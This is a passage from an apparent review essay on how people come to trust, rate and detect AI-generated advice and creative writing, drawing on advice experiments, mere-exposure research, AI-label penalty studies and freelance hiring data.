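| Loss | 33% | 39% |

Players who had followed the advice were less satisfied with a draw than with a win, while those who had overruled it were about as likely to overrule it again after a draw as after a win. Gill and colleagues see this pattern as self-serving.

Reliance didn't grow partly because the algorithm was only slightly better than the players. Always following it would have raised their chance of winning a round from 30.8% to 35.2% and cut their chance of losing from 35.3% to 30.6%. With an edge that small, a player's own choices would match or beat the algorithm's over 50 rounds about 30% of the time. Forty rounds of share prices gave much clearer evidence of whether an algorithm was better.

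A cleaner test would vary the feedback people receive. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a study of how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, proposes giving some participants feedback on the AI's accuracy and others feedback on both the AI's judgments and their own. The share-price and rock–paper–scissors experiments did not vary feedback this way, because participants in both could see how they and the algorithm had done.

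Research on writing suggests that trust in AI doesn't simply replace confidence in oneself. *Authorship Drift* (2026) tracked people as they wrote with a large language model. Their trust in the model rose by 0.11 points per turn on a seven-point scale, while their confidence in their own ability tended to fall. But self-confidence fell less among the writers who trusted the model more. If trust in the model had been replacing self-confidence, the opposite would be more likely.

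### Language models that give bad advice

Unlike the advisers in most of these experiments, a chatbot can argue. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people see through persuasive but unreliable advice. In the first experiment, 123 students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. It argued for the right answer in all, half or none of a student's first four conversations, and the student learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

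The table shows how often the model won the student over when they disagreed.

| Model's record | First conversation | Fourth conversation | Fifth conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Right half the time | 77% | 54% | 80% |
| Always wrong | 56% | 35% | 61% |

Trust in the unreliable models fell over only four conversations. For the fifth, the researchers chose a question that each student was unsure about, whereas the students had answered the earlier questions confidently. The rebound in that conversation therefore doesn't mean that the students had forgiven the models. Even so, a model that had been wrong all four times persuaded 61% of students, when random switching would have produced about 40%. People seem to lower their standard for advice when they have no firm view of their own, even if they have good reason to distrust the adviser.

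The students knew that the consistently wrong model was often wrong. They rated the frequency of its incorrect statements at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.0 for the consistently right model. They were less sure why it was wrong, and thought honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely.

Another experiment compared language models with other participants as advisers. The models persuaded people 83% of the time and the humans 65%, and a record of helpful advice increased persuasion more for the models than for the humans. These results aren't directly comparable with the apparently opposite finding from Chacon and colleagues, whose penalty appeared when the advice was inaccurate. The advisers in this experiment had been right at least half the time. The models may also have argued better, so the gap doesn't show that people held them to a lower standard.

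Trust in language models can also fall over longer periods of use. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) surveyed students who used GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code. Right after they first used it, 49% trusted it more and 17% trusted it less. After extended use, 39% trusted it more and 37% trusted it less. The students also agreed more strongly that they could predict how Copilot would behave, as one would expect if they were learning its actual strengths and weaknesses. Programmers can run code and see whether it works, so they get feedback that many other users of AI do not.

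### When nobody reveals the right answer

In almost all of the experiments so far, participants learned the correct answer within moments. Outside the laboratory, someone who asks a chatbot about a career move may wait years for the result, and even then won't know how much the advice contributed. Other tasks, such as writing a condolence letter, have no single correct answer.

Jones and colleagues repeated their first experiment with 128 students who received no feedback between conversations. They expected these students to pick up indirect clues, such as contradictions or pushy arguments, and to rely more on the helpful model, but the students did not. Across the experiments, people who received feedback followed a consistently helpful model 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers found no sign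 that a helpful record made a model more persuasive.

So the learning in the feedback experiments does not automatically carry over to work whose quality stays hidden. This applies to deserved trust as well as deserved distrust, since the students did not come to trust a reliable system more either. However, five short conversations are a limited test, and most of the students found the questions hard. An expert reading AI work in her own field can check some of it against what she already knows, and so provides some of the feedback herself.

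People's opinions of an AI can still change without feedback. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), people discussed personal relationships with a chatbot for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. Some of the chatbots used information about the person, while others started afresh each day. With either version, people's ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness each rose by about 0.14 points a day. People also became more willing to accept its advice, by about 0.08 points a day in the group without personalization. Their ratings of how appropriate its responses were stayed level, so they were not simply rating everything higher.

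The chatbots also seem to have become more appealing relative to human advisers. After the five days, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. In two of the three groups, including the one without personalization, they had become less comfortable asking people. Comfort affects whose advice people get to judge, though it isn't quite a standard for the quality of that advice.

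Some of the rise may be due to which participants stayed in the study. About 10% of those who started dropped out, and Akbulut and colleagues analyzed only the 992 people who finished and passed at least one attention check.

The same problem is worse in surveys that compare users with non-users. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) reports that regular use was the strongest predictor of trust in the models' output on every topic from elections to health. But people who already trusted the models are presumably more likely to become regular users. By contrast, *Algorithm Aversion Persists* (Kilburn and Jackson, 2025) found that people with prior experience trusted decision aids less.

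People in the five-day study came to think better of the chatbot even though the researchers never showed them that it was right. Some may have tried its advice at home and found that it helped, or learned to ask it better questions. Others may simply have got used to it.

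## Whether familiarity alone makes people like something more

Familiarity alone can make people like something more. The psychologist Robert Zajonc made the classic case for this mere-exposure effect in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968). In his first experiment, 72 people practiced pronouncing nonsense words, which they saw on cards for about two seconds at a time. Each person saw some words once and others 2, 5, 10 or 25 times. Zajonc then told them the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess how good or bad each word's meaning was, on a scale from 0 to 6. They also rated two words they had never seen.

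Zajonc varied how often each person saw each word, so a word that one person saw 25 times might be new to another. All twelve words got better ratings from people who had seen them at least five times than from people who had seen them at most twice. If repetition made no difference, that would happen about once in 4,000 tries.

People might have preferred the common words because those words had become easier to pronounce. In the second experiment, people therefore only looked at characters resembling Chinese ones, and repetition improved the ratings of 11 of the 12. In the third, people saw yearbook photographs of men and rated how much they might like each man. Repetition improved the ratings of 9 of the 12 photographs. In all three experiments, people on average rated items they had never seen before slightly below the middle of the scale, so repetition was at least partly overcoming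 a mild dislike of unfamiliar things.

Ratings rose with the logarithm of the number of viewings, so each doubling raised them by the same amount, and the gain from each extra viewing shrank quickly. Zajonc used this to explain why another team had found no effect with ordinary English words. Twenty-four more viewings raise the rating less than 1% as much for someone who has already seen a word 1,000 times as for someone who has seen it once. If the effect applies to AI work at all, it should raise newcomers' ratings the most and have little further effect on those of daily chatbot users.

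### Where the liking stops

Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis pooled the first two decades of experiments. It found that repeated exposure had a moderate effect on liking when people saw different items mixed together in one series, but no significant effect when they saw a single item over and over (Mrkva and Van Boven, 2020, *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*). The experiments stopped after about 21 exposures on average, but in many of them ratings had already begun to fall (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2022, *Discovery Dynamics*).

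Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, pooled 268 curves from 81 articles. They described the curves with a quadratic equation:

liking = a + b × exposures + c × exposures²

Overall, liking rose at first with repeated exposure and later fell. This pattern appeared for things people saw but not for things they heard.

A fitted quadratic can rise and then fall even if liking never falls. Suppose liking equals the natural logarithm of (1 + exposures), which rises ever more slowly. Fitting a quadratic to the six exposure counts that Zajonc used (0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 25) gives a linear coefficient of b = 0.30 and a squared coefficient of c = −0.0074. The fitted curve peaks at about 20 exposures, although liking is still rising at 25. The pooled curves are therefore good evidence that the benefit of repetition shrinks, but weaker evidence that people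 eventually tire of what they see.

Music streaming gives more direct evidence about boredom. Sguerra and colleagues at the streaming service Deezer studied 125,000 users who had each come across at least one of 124 newly released songs 40 times within two months. They recorded how often a user let the song play for at least 30 seconds. Interest rose very slightly over the first few exposures, peaked around the twelfth and then declined. On the fitted curve, the chance of listening was about 79% at the second exposure, just under 80% at the twelfth and about 75% at the fortieth. For classic rock albums, which most listeners presumably knew already, interest only declined.

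Few people other than fans hear a song 40 times in two months. A second Deezer dataset, in Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin's *Ex2Vec* (2023), suggests that this affects the results. Interest rose and then fell among listeners who heard a song 17 to 50 times, but only fell among those who heard it 5 to 16 times. People stop playing songs that bore them, so a researcher who looks only at long listening records is selecting for songs that grew on people.

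Familiarity doesn't always make people like something more. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that Chow and colleagues showed photographs of faces to 50 younger and 50 older adults in each of four experiments. Neither age group came to prefer the faces they had seen more often.

### Ease, or comfort followed by boredom

One explanation for the effect is that a picture is easier to process if you have seen it before, and people either enjoy that ease or mistake it for liking the picture. If they are mistaking it, they should discount the feeling once they realize it comes from repetition. An editor who recognizes a chatbot's habitual phrasing might then attribute its smoothness to having read so much of it.

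The psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed that repetition has two opposing effects on liking. People are wary of new things and grow comfortable with them when nothing bad happens, but they also grow more bored with each repetition, until the boredom outweighs the comfort. Zajonc's fourth experiment supports the part about wariness. He measured skin conductance, a sign of arousal, in 14 people as they looked at nonsense words. Their reaction to a word shrank with repetition and leveled off after seven or eight viewings, while a new word still provoked a strong reaction late in the session.

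Ease of processing doesn't readily explain why liking would eventually fall, since a picture should be no harder to take in on the fiftieth viewing than on the tenth. Zajonc rejected the ease-of-processing explanation in *Mere Exposure* (2001). But Montoya and colleagues concluded that none of the existing models, including Berlyne's, adequately explains the data.

Mrkva and Van Boven argue that repetition increases liking mainly by making an item stand out from the others around it. They compared earlier experiments in which people saw certain Chinese characters nine times and rated them from −3 to 3. The average rating of those characters was 0.77 when the other characters appeared three times, 0.20 when some appeared 81 times, and −0.02 when some appeared 243 times. Because these experiments also differed in other ways, Mrkva and Van Boven ran one that varied relative and absolute frequency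 separately. Relative frequency increased liking, and absolute frequency had no significant effect. On this account, reading more AI text would make people like it more only if it also became a larger share of what they read.

### Good paintings and bad ones

Cutting (2003), in *Gustave Caillebotte, French Impressionism, and mere exposure*, looked for the effect outside the laboratory. He assembled 66 pairs of Impressionist pictures, matched for artist, style, period and subject. Over 20 months, he and an assistant counted how often each picture appeared in books in Cornell University's libraries. He then asked people which picture in each pair they liked better.

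| Viewers | Pairs shown | Choices for the more reproduced picture |
|---|---|---|
| 166 undergraduates | 66 | 59% |
| 19 faculty members and graduate students | 25 | 57% |
| 112 undergraduates | 25 | 58% |
| Children aged 6–9 | 24 | 51% |
| 116 undergraduates who had seen the rarer pictures more often in class | 51 | 48% |

The first group of undergraduates said they recognized less than 3% of the pictures, so they can't often have chosen a picture because they knew it was famous. But books may reproduce some pictures more often because they are better, and adults may prefer them for the same reason. The children's results don't settle this, because children have seen fewer paintings but may also be worse judges of quality.

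Cutting addressed the problem in his last experiment by changing what people had seen. Over 21 lectures, he showed students the rarer picture of each pair four times and the more common one once, for two seconds each and without comment. When they later chose between the two, they picked the common one 48% of the time, while the first group had picked it 57% of the time for the same 51 pairs. The quality of the pictures had not changed, so the drop suggests that exposure matters. Cutting was comparing classes two years apart rather than randomly assigned groups, but it is hard to see why a later class would happen to prefer the rarer pictures.

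Cutting used only admired painters. Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) wanted to know whether repetition would also make people like bad paintings more, according to the University of Leeds's announcement of their paper, *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*. People liked the work of Thomas Kinkade, the study's bad painter, less after seeing it more. The results for John Everett Millais, its good painter, were roughly similar to Cutting's.

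In a later article, *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, Cutting objected that one bad painter cannot represent all bad art, though he accepted that repetition may affect bad art differently. The way Meskin and colleagues chose the paintings is also a problem. They had considered using Eloyan, another supposedly bad painter, but dropped him because they came to like his pictures more over time. They reasoned that if the pictures were really bad, they would have come to like them less. This is partly circular, because it uses the predicted result to decide which paintings count as bad.

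If repeated viewing does reveal quality, exposure would make people better judges rather than more lenient ones, and they would come to like good AI work more and poor AI work less. The reviewer in the earlier example at first accepts 50% of good submissions and 10% of bad ones. If familiarity made everything more appealing to her, her standard would fall. If exposure instead taught her to see quality, she might accept 60% of the good and 5% of the bad. Her d′ would then rise from 1.28 to 1.90, while her c would barely move (from 0.64 to 0.70) and her acceptance rate would rise only from 30% to 32.5%.

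The Kinkade result has other possible explanations. Cutting notes that in Bornstein's review, six of nine studies found a stronger exposure effect for complex items than for simple ones, so people may tire sooner of pictures with less to discover. Mrkva and Van Boven find that repetition makes opinions more extreme, which would work against any gain in liking for a picture people already disliked. A better test would use pictures that people like at first but critics consider poor. If repetition only strengthens first impressions, people should like these pictures more over time, but if it reveals quality, they should like them less.

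### New work from a familiar source

People who review AI work usually see new pieces from the same system, or from systems with similar styles, and seldom see the same piece twenty times. Cutting points out that almost all mere-exposure experiments repeat an identical item. None of the experiments described above used pictures, music or prose made by AI. Applying their results to AI work assumes that liking spreads from the items people have seen to new ones of the same kind.

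There is some evidence that familiarity alone makes people like something more. Gordon and Holyoak (1983) found that people came to like new items that resembled the ones they had seen repeatedly. Monahan, Murphy and Zajonc (2000), in *Subliminal Mere Exposure*, flashed Chinese characters or random polygons at students for 5 milliseconds, too briefly to identify. Some students saw 5 items five times each, and others saw 25 different items once each. The students then rated items on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.03 for items they had seen, 2.94 for new items of the same kind and 2.56 for items of the other kind. The difference between the first two ratings was not statistically significant.

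The students who saw 25 different items once each are the closest parallel to a person who reads many different AI essays. They too rated new items of the familiar kind higher than did a control group that had seen nothing beforehand. But they saw each item for only five milliseconds, while people read essays for much longer, and essays contain arguments and mistakes.

Students who saw repeated items also liked unrelated shapes more than other students did. In a separate experiment, repetition improved people's mood. A reviewer who comes to like everything more in this way has not lowered her standard for AI work relative to other work.

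The increase in liking may also be limited to the particular items people have seen. Zajonc describes a 1937 experiment in which Abraham Maslow showed a class 15 paintings by great masters on four successive days. Six days later, he showed them again, mixed with 15 unfamiliar paintings by the same artists. The students preferred the ones they had already seen, so seeing some of a painter's work did not raise their liking for the painter's other pictures as much. Maslow didn't include unfamiliar painters for comparison, so it is unclear whether liking for those other pictures rose at all. Zajonc also warns that students in many of these early experiments answered aloud and could influence one another.

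Cutting suggests a better design, in which people see many landscapes by Alfred Sisley and are then tested on whether they prefer his other landscapes to Camille Pissarro's. In a version for AI, one group could read stories by a language model for several weeks while another reads stories by a human author. Both groups would then judge new stories from each source without knowing who wrote them, since knowing that a work is by AI can change its rating. If the first group liked the model's new stories more than the second group did, but did not like the human author's new stories more, then familiarity with the model's work would have increased liking for its new stories. Boredom could also carry over to new stories if readers grew tired of phrases the model often repeats.

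### Liking a chatbot and wanting to keep using it

People can also keep wanting something they enjoy less than they used to. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran two trials with people in the UK. In one, 2,028 people talked to a chatbot for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people talked to it once and answered further questions a month later. The researchers altered the chatbot's internal processing to create versions whose behavior ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, and assigned people to them at random.

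In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was only 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking chatbots had fallen by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones had risen by 0.19. An average of the two would have shown almost no change, so familiarity did not make chatbots in general more or less engaging.

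Over the same period, people became more attached to the chatbots. Their sadness when conversations ended rose by about 1.9 points a week, and faster with the warmer versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, so some of it may have been reluctance to give up a routine. But their sense that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a week. The relationship-seeking versions also made people more inclined to seek AI companionship. Continued use of an AI system is therefore not good evidence that people like it as much as they once did.

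These trials measured how people felt about conversations, not whether they would accept a piece of work. Ratings of helpfulness come closest to a judgment of work. People found the warm and cold versions equally helpful throughout the month, although those who discussed emotional topics found the chatbot less helpful over time than those who discussed politics. In Google DeepMind's five-day study, by contrast, ratings of the chatbot's usefulness rose from day to day. That study used a different chatbot and different questions, but such gains may be limited to the first few days of use.

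## Stories and pictures labelled as made by AI

People usually rate a story or picture lower if they think AI made it. To measure this drop, called the label penalty, researchers show all participants the same work but tell some, chosen at random, that a person made it and the rest that AI did. The experiments on labeled advice used the same method.

Some researchers also show one group the work without a label, to find out whether the AI label lowers ratings or the human label raises them. This group isn't entirely neutral, because readers may guess who wrote the work, and their guesses may change as AI writing becomes more common.

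The label penalty amounts to a stricter standard for AI work. Suppose an editor prints any story she scores at least 6 out of 10, and the AI label lowers her scores by 6%. An AI story must then be good enough to score about 6.4 under a human name. If exposure to AI work narrowed the gap between her standards for AI and human stories, the penalty would shrink over time.

### Sixteen experiments in fifteen months

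In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans report 16 preregistered experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants. They ran the experiments from March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, to June 2024. In most experiments, each person read and rated one short piece by ChatGPT. The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, an article from Michigan Ross, Berg's business school.

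In the first four experiments, people rated creativity, quality and enjoyment from 1 to 7, so the results are easy to compare. The table averages the three ratings.

| Texts | Participants | Human label | AI label | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-verse poems | 1,342 | 4.85 | 4.62 | 4.8% |
| Poems and prose in different moods | 2,755 | 5.03 | 4.79 | 4.7% |
| Stories in the first or third person | 2,753 | 5.24 | 4.99 | 4.8% |
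| Stories about humans, animals or aliens | 2,739 | 5.19 | 4.94 | 4.8% |

Each penalty is uncertain by about two or three percentage points either way, so their near-perfect agreement is partly luck. Still, the penalty shows no sign of declining, even though the team switched to a better model, GPT-4, for the third experiment.

In later experiments, readers instead rated how appealing the text was, so those penalties are hard to compare with the earlier ones. In the last experiment, Raj and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's writing with five prize-winning stories from 2018–2022. The AI label still lowered the stories' appeal, by 0.39 points. Telling readers that a person had written the story with AI's help lowered it by the same amount.

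The apparent growth in the penalty across the team's papers is more likely due to different texts and samples than to a change in readers. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), a draft from March 2023, reported that disclosing AI authorship had no meaningful effect on ratings. Raj and colleagues withdrew the draft in June 2024. The poetry experiment in the table also dates from March 2023, and it found a penalty of 4.8%.

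Raj and colleagues also asked participants how familiar they were with ChatGPT and similar tools, and found no consistent relationship between familiarity and the penalty. This suggests that knowing the tools well doesn't by itself make people more lenient, although people who choose to use AI may have differed from the others to begin with.

### Effort and authenticity

Seeing good AI work should reduce the penalty if readers mark AI work down because they underestimate what AI can do. The penalty may persist if they instead value the human effort behind a story, since seeing more AI work may only confirm that AI writes with very little effort.

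The evidence favors the second explanation. In one experiment, Raj and colleagues had some participants first read an article about AI's impressive emotional or intellectual abilities, and the penalty did not shrink. Giving the AI a name and a gender didn't reliably reduce the penalty either. It made the penalty worse in one experiment, but this effect did not appear in two repetitions. In every experiment that measured authenticity, people found the AI-labeled text less authentic, and this difference statistically accounted for its lower ratings.

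Perceived effort matters too. In the experiment with first- and third-person stories, the AI label lowered people's estimates of the effort behind a story far more than it lowered their ratings. Among people who credited a story with equal effort, those who saw the AI label rated it slightly higher. This comparison doesn't prove that lower perceived effort causes the penalty, because people who enjoy a story may assume it took longer to write.

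Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, measured the difference in perceived effort. They had people read one of two 200-word stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They named the author as Claude or as J. Taylor, a short fiction writer, or gave no name. People estimated how long the author had spent on the story. The typical estimate was 148 minutes for Taylor, 6 minutes for Claude and 75 minutes when no author was named. In all three conditions, people who gave longer estimates tended to enjoy the story more.

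### A small experiment without a clear penalty

Despite this large gap in perceived effort, Todasco and Cesare found no reliable effect of the label on ratings. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.72 when the label named Taylor, 4.52 when it named Claude and 4.37 when no author was named.

This result is consistent with Raj and colleagues' findings. Claude's average was 4% below Taylor's, which is close to the penalties in the table. With only 254 readers across three groups, the 95% confidence interval runs from a penalty of about 14% to a bonus of about 5%. Todasco and Cesare acknowledge that their experiment was too small to detect small effects. They had about 80 readers per label and would have needed about 780 to reliably detect a true difference of this size.

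They also excluded 43 of their original 300 participants for forgetting who the author was. This was most common among people who read one particular story under Taylor's name. If some of those readers forgot Taylor because the story sounded like a machine's, excluding them would have raised the average for the human label.

Readers also differed in ways the average doesn't show. People with a more positive attitude to AI were much more willing than others to recommend the story when it carried Claude's name, but only slightly more willing when it carried Taylor's. Readers who disliked AI preferred the supposedly human story, while enthusiasts did not. If exposure made enthusiasts more lenient and skeptics stricter, the average penalty could stay the same.

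### Two passages side by side

Editors often choose between submissions instead of rating each one by itself. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) gave 556 people such choices in spring 2025. Both passages in a pair retold the same trivial incident on a bus in a given style, such as Cockney or a sonnet. One came from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), and GPT-4 wrote the other. For each of five styles, people chose the passage that matched it better.

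| Labels | Share of choices for the AI passage |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Correct | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% |

Readers slightly preferred GPT-4's passages when they didn't know who had written them, and lost that preference when they knew. Swapping the labels shifted 13.7% of choices. Because both labels changed at once, the experiment can't show whether readers were marking down the AI or giving extra credit to the human.

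The labels also weren't evenly matched, since one named Queneau, a celebrated author, and his translator, while the other named GPT-4. Some of the 13.7 points may therefore reflect Queneau's reputation. Haverals and Martin later tried plainer labels, but only on AI models acting as judges. Those models had a stronger bias against AI work than the human readers did, and the plainer labels didn't remove it, but people might respond differently.

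If readers' impressions of each passage follow a bell curve, a shift of this size implies a label penalty of roughly 0.25 standard deviations, compared with about 0.18 in Raj and colleagues' first four experiments and 0.14 in Todasco and Cesare's. The largest figure comes from the experiment that used a famous author and showed readers both labels, so it is poor evidence that the penalty grew between 2023 and 2025, though the three figures give no sign that it disappeared.

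### AI stories that readers prefer

Sears and Weisberg's *Bot or not* (Cambridge University Press, 2026) varies both the real author and the label to test whether better AI writing removes the penalty. In the main experiment, as reported in the preprint, 1,498 people each read a story by either a person or ChatGPT. For each story, the researchers told half the readers that a person had written it and the other half that ChatGPT had.

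In a study whose published version has 1,682 participants, people found ChatGPT's story better and more absorbing than the human one. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) reports an AI advantage of 6% for quality and 8% for engagement. Participants also liked either story more when they believed a person had written it. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that AI stories labelled as human-written got the highest ratings. Earlier research described in the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) also found that the AI label lowered ratings, whoever had written the story.

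Higher quality can therefore hide a label penalty. Suppose readers would rate AI stories 6% higher than human stories without labels, and the AI label lowers their ratings by 6.2%, as it did in Raj and colleagues' experiments. Correctly labeled AI and human stories would then get almost identical ratings, and a researcher who saw only these ratings would wrongly conclude that readers judged both by the same standard. If AI stories improved further, their ratings would exceed the human ones even if no reader became more lenient.

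### Favorite pictures and their supposed makers

Outside the laboratory, many stories and pictures carry no reliable label, so people have to guess whether AI made them. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) shows that these guesses depend on how much people like the work. It analyzes a test that the blog Astral Codex Ten ran in late 2024, in which 11,123 people judged whether humans or AI had made each of 50 pictures. AI had made 26 of them, and the median participant got 60% right.

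Of the 9,152 participants who named a favorite picture and judged its origin, 76.6% thought that a human had made it. Other people thought this about the same pictures 54.6% of the time. For all 50 pictures, people who chose the picture as their favorite were more likely to think that a human had made it, and the association was similar for AI and human pictures.

Among participants with the most negative opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favorite, compared with 60% of those with the most positive opinion. In every opinion group, between a third and two-fifths of participants chose as their favorite an AI picture that they thought a human had made.

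People may enjoy a picture more because they believe a human made it, or they may take their enjoyment as evidence that a human made it. Participants named their favorites after judging all the pictures, so they may also have tried to be consistent by choosing one they had already called human. But Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in an earlier poetry experiment, where 230 people rated each poem before guessing its author. For each additional point on a seven-point scale, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess that a human had written the poem. Neither dataset can establish whether belief influences enjoyment or the reverse.

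Whatever the cause, misattribution could stop people from learning how good AI work is. Suppose someone sees 100 AI pictures and loves 20 of them. If she recognizes as AI-made 23% of the pictures she loves and 45% of the rest, she will identify about 5 that she loves and 36 that she doesn't. She will then love only about one in nine of the pictures she knows are AI-made, although she loves one in five of all the AI pictures she sees. Her low opinion of AI art could therefore persist even as she enjoys more of it.

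### Getting better at spotting AI text

This problem should be smaller for people who can recognize AI work reliably, and people who frequently use AI for writing often can. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), people judged whether AI had written each of 300 nonfiction articles. The majority vote of five frequent users was wrong about only one article. A majority vote of five independent judges who were each right 93% of the time would be about as accurate. The frequent users had received no special training in detection and relied partly on words that AI models overuse.

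Most readers do much worse. In two further experiments with 905 people, Sears and Weisberg found that participants as a group did no better than chance at telling ChatGPT's stories from human ones. People who considered themselves more expert in AI were right more often, but expertise in fiction was not associated with better performance. Practice with AI could plausibly explain this, though people who easily notice its style may also be more likely to take an interest in it.

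When work is unlabeled, people who get better at recognizing what AI made can appear to be judging it more strictly. Suppose a reader takes 0.4 points off any story she believes AI wrote. At first she can only guess, so she suspects half of the AI stories and half of the human ones, and both kinds lose 0.2 points on average. After a year of using a chatbot, she recognizes 90% of the AI stories and wrongly suspects 5% of the human ones. The AI stories now lose an average of 0.36 points and the human stories 0.02. A researcher would see the gap between them grow from zero to 0.34 points, even though the reader still takes the same 0.4 points off any story she believes AI wrote.

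In an experiment with labels, better recognition of AI writing could make the penalty for an AI label look smaller than it is. Readers who know ChatGPT's style may not believe a label that credits a ChatGPT story to a person. If 30% of readers disbelieved the human label and marked the story down anyway, a true penalty of 6.2% would appear to be 4.3%. The penalty would seem to fall as readers became more experienced, even if none became more lenient. Raj and colleagues reduce this risk by using prize-winning human stories, though experienced readers might then doubt the AI label.

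### Different readers in different years

Michigan Ross notes that it is still unclear whether the penalty will persist, shrink or reverse as AI writing spreads. Comparing experiments from different years can't show whether individual readers' judgments change, because each experiment tested new people, and some groups may have been stricter than others. The shrinking average in Zehnle and colleagues' synthesis has the same limitation.

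The texts and models also change. Haverals and Martin gave GPT-4 only a short instruction for each style. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) found that readers preferred the work of AI models trained on a particular author's books to that of expert human writers. An AI label might lower the same reader's rating of a clumsy imitation more or less than their rating of a polished story. Readers' associations with the label have probably changed too, since a reader in early 2023 may never have seen a good AI story.

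Publication dates can also be misleading. Raj and colleagues ran their experiments two to three years before publishing them in a journal in 2026. Haverals and Martin's 2026 paper describes how people in spring 2025 judged the work of a model that was already out of date.

Even with identical texts and similar readers, a change would be hard to detect. Researchers using a single seven-point rating would need roughly 2,300 readers per label in each of the two years to have an 80% chance of detecting that a 6.2% penalty had halved. Most of the experiments above had far fewer readers.

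A better test would follow the same readers for months and give them new stories with randomized labels each time, so that rereading the same story couldn't affect the ratings. The researchers could also pick some readers at random to read a lot of AI fiction between sessions. However, readers who keep seeing these labels may work out what the study is about and start giving the answers they consider fair.

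## Written work in hiring and on Wikipedia after AI text became common

Employers reading job applications usually don't know whether AI helped write them, unlike readers in the label experiments. Two studies of Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short online jobs, show how employers responded once AI-written cover letters became common. Workers apply with a price and a short proposal that serves as a cover letter. In April 2023, the site gave members on certain paid plans a tool that writes this letter with one click. Employers can't see who used it.

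### What a tailored letter was worth

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 2.7 million applications for 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. To measure how well each application letter fitted the job, they had a language model score it on nine questions. Five were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the post and understood the task's goal, and four were about general qualities such as clear English and relevant experience. The tailoring questions counted double, and the final scale ran from 0 to 18. Letters that workers had copied almost word for word from their other applications got no points for tailoring.

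Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, raising a letter's score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as lowering their bid by $25.67. The average bid was about $149. For jobs posted after late March 2024, the same improvement was worth $14.85. Scores had also become more spread out, so the value of one point fell by a larger proportion, from about $9.20 to $3.30.

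Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, analyzed 5.8 million applications for 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing between January and September 2023, the months around the tool's launch. They used a simpler measure of tailoring, which scored the similarity between the words in the letter and the job post from 0 to 1, giving more weight to words that were rare in other texts. Before the launch, applicants whose letters were one standard deviation more similar to the post had a 17% better chance of winning the job. Afterwards, similarity no longer predicted job offers, and its link with callbacks, in which an employer starts a private chat with an applicant, fell by half.

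In both studies, employers came to rely more on reputation, a score the site calculates from a worker's past jobs and reviews. The first two rows of the table give the price cut equivalent to a one-standard-deviation improvement. The last two give how much the probability of a callback rises with each one-unit increase in the score.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailoring, Galdin and Silbert | $25.67 | $14.85 | −42% |
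| Reputation, Galdin and Silbert | $27.96 | $46.24 | +65% |
| Tailoring, Cui and colleagues | 0.037 | 0.018 | −52% |
| Reputation, Cui and colleagues | 0.059 | 0.072 | +22% |

Employers may have seemed to care more about reputation simply because they were reading less. The site lists applicants with the best reputations first, and the average number of applications per job in Galdin and Silbert's data rose from 29 to 63, so some employers may have stopped after the first screen. But the figures in the table from Galdin and Silbert cover only applications that employers probably looked at, and Cui and colleagues saw no large increase in applications.

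### Why polish lost its value

Galdin and Silbert explain the change with the economist Michael Spence's theory of signaling. Good workers understand a job post more quickly, so tailoring a letter takes them less effort and more of them do it. Employers then learn that a tailored letter tends to come from a good worker. Before ChatGPT, workers took an average of only a minute and a half from opening a post to applying, but the same worker's letters scored higher when she spent longer on them. Workers who had spent longer were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

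AI removed most of the effort of writing a cover letter. Letters written with the site's tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for letters from before ChatGPT. Among the letters written with the tool, those that took longer scored lower. Cui and colleagues found that access to the tool helped weaker writers the most, narrowing the gap between them and stronger writers.

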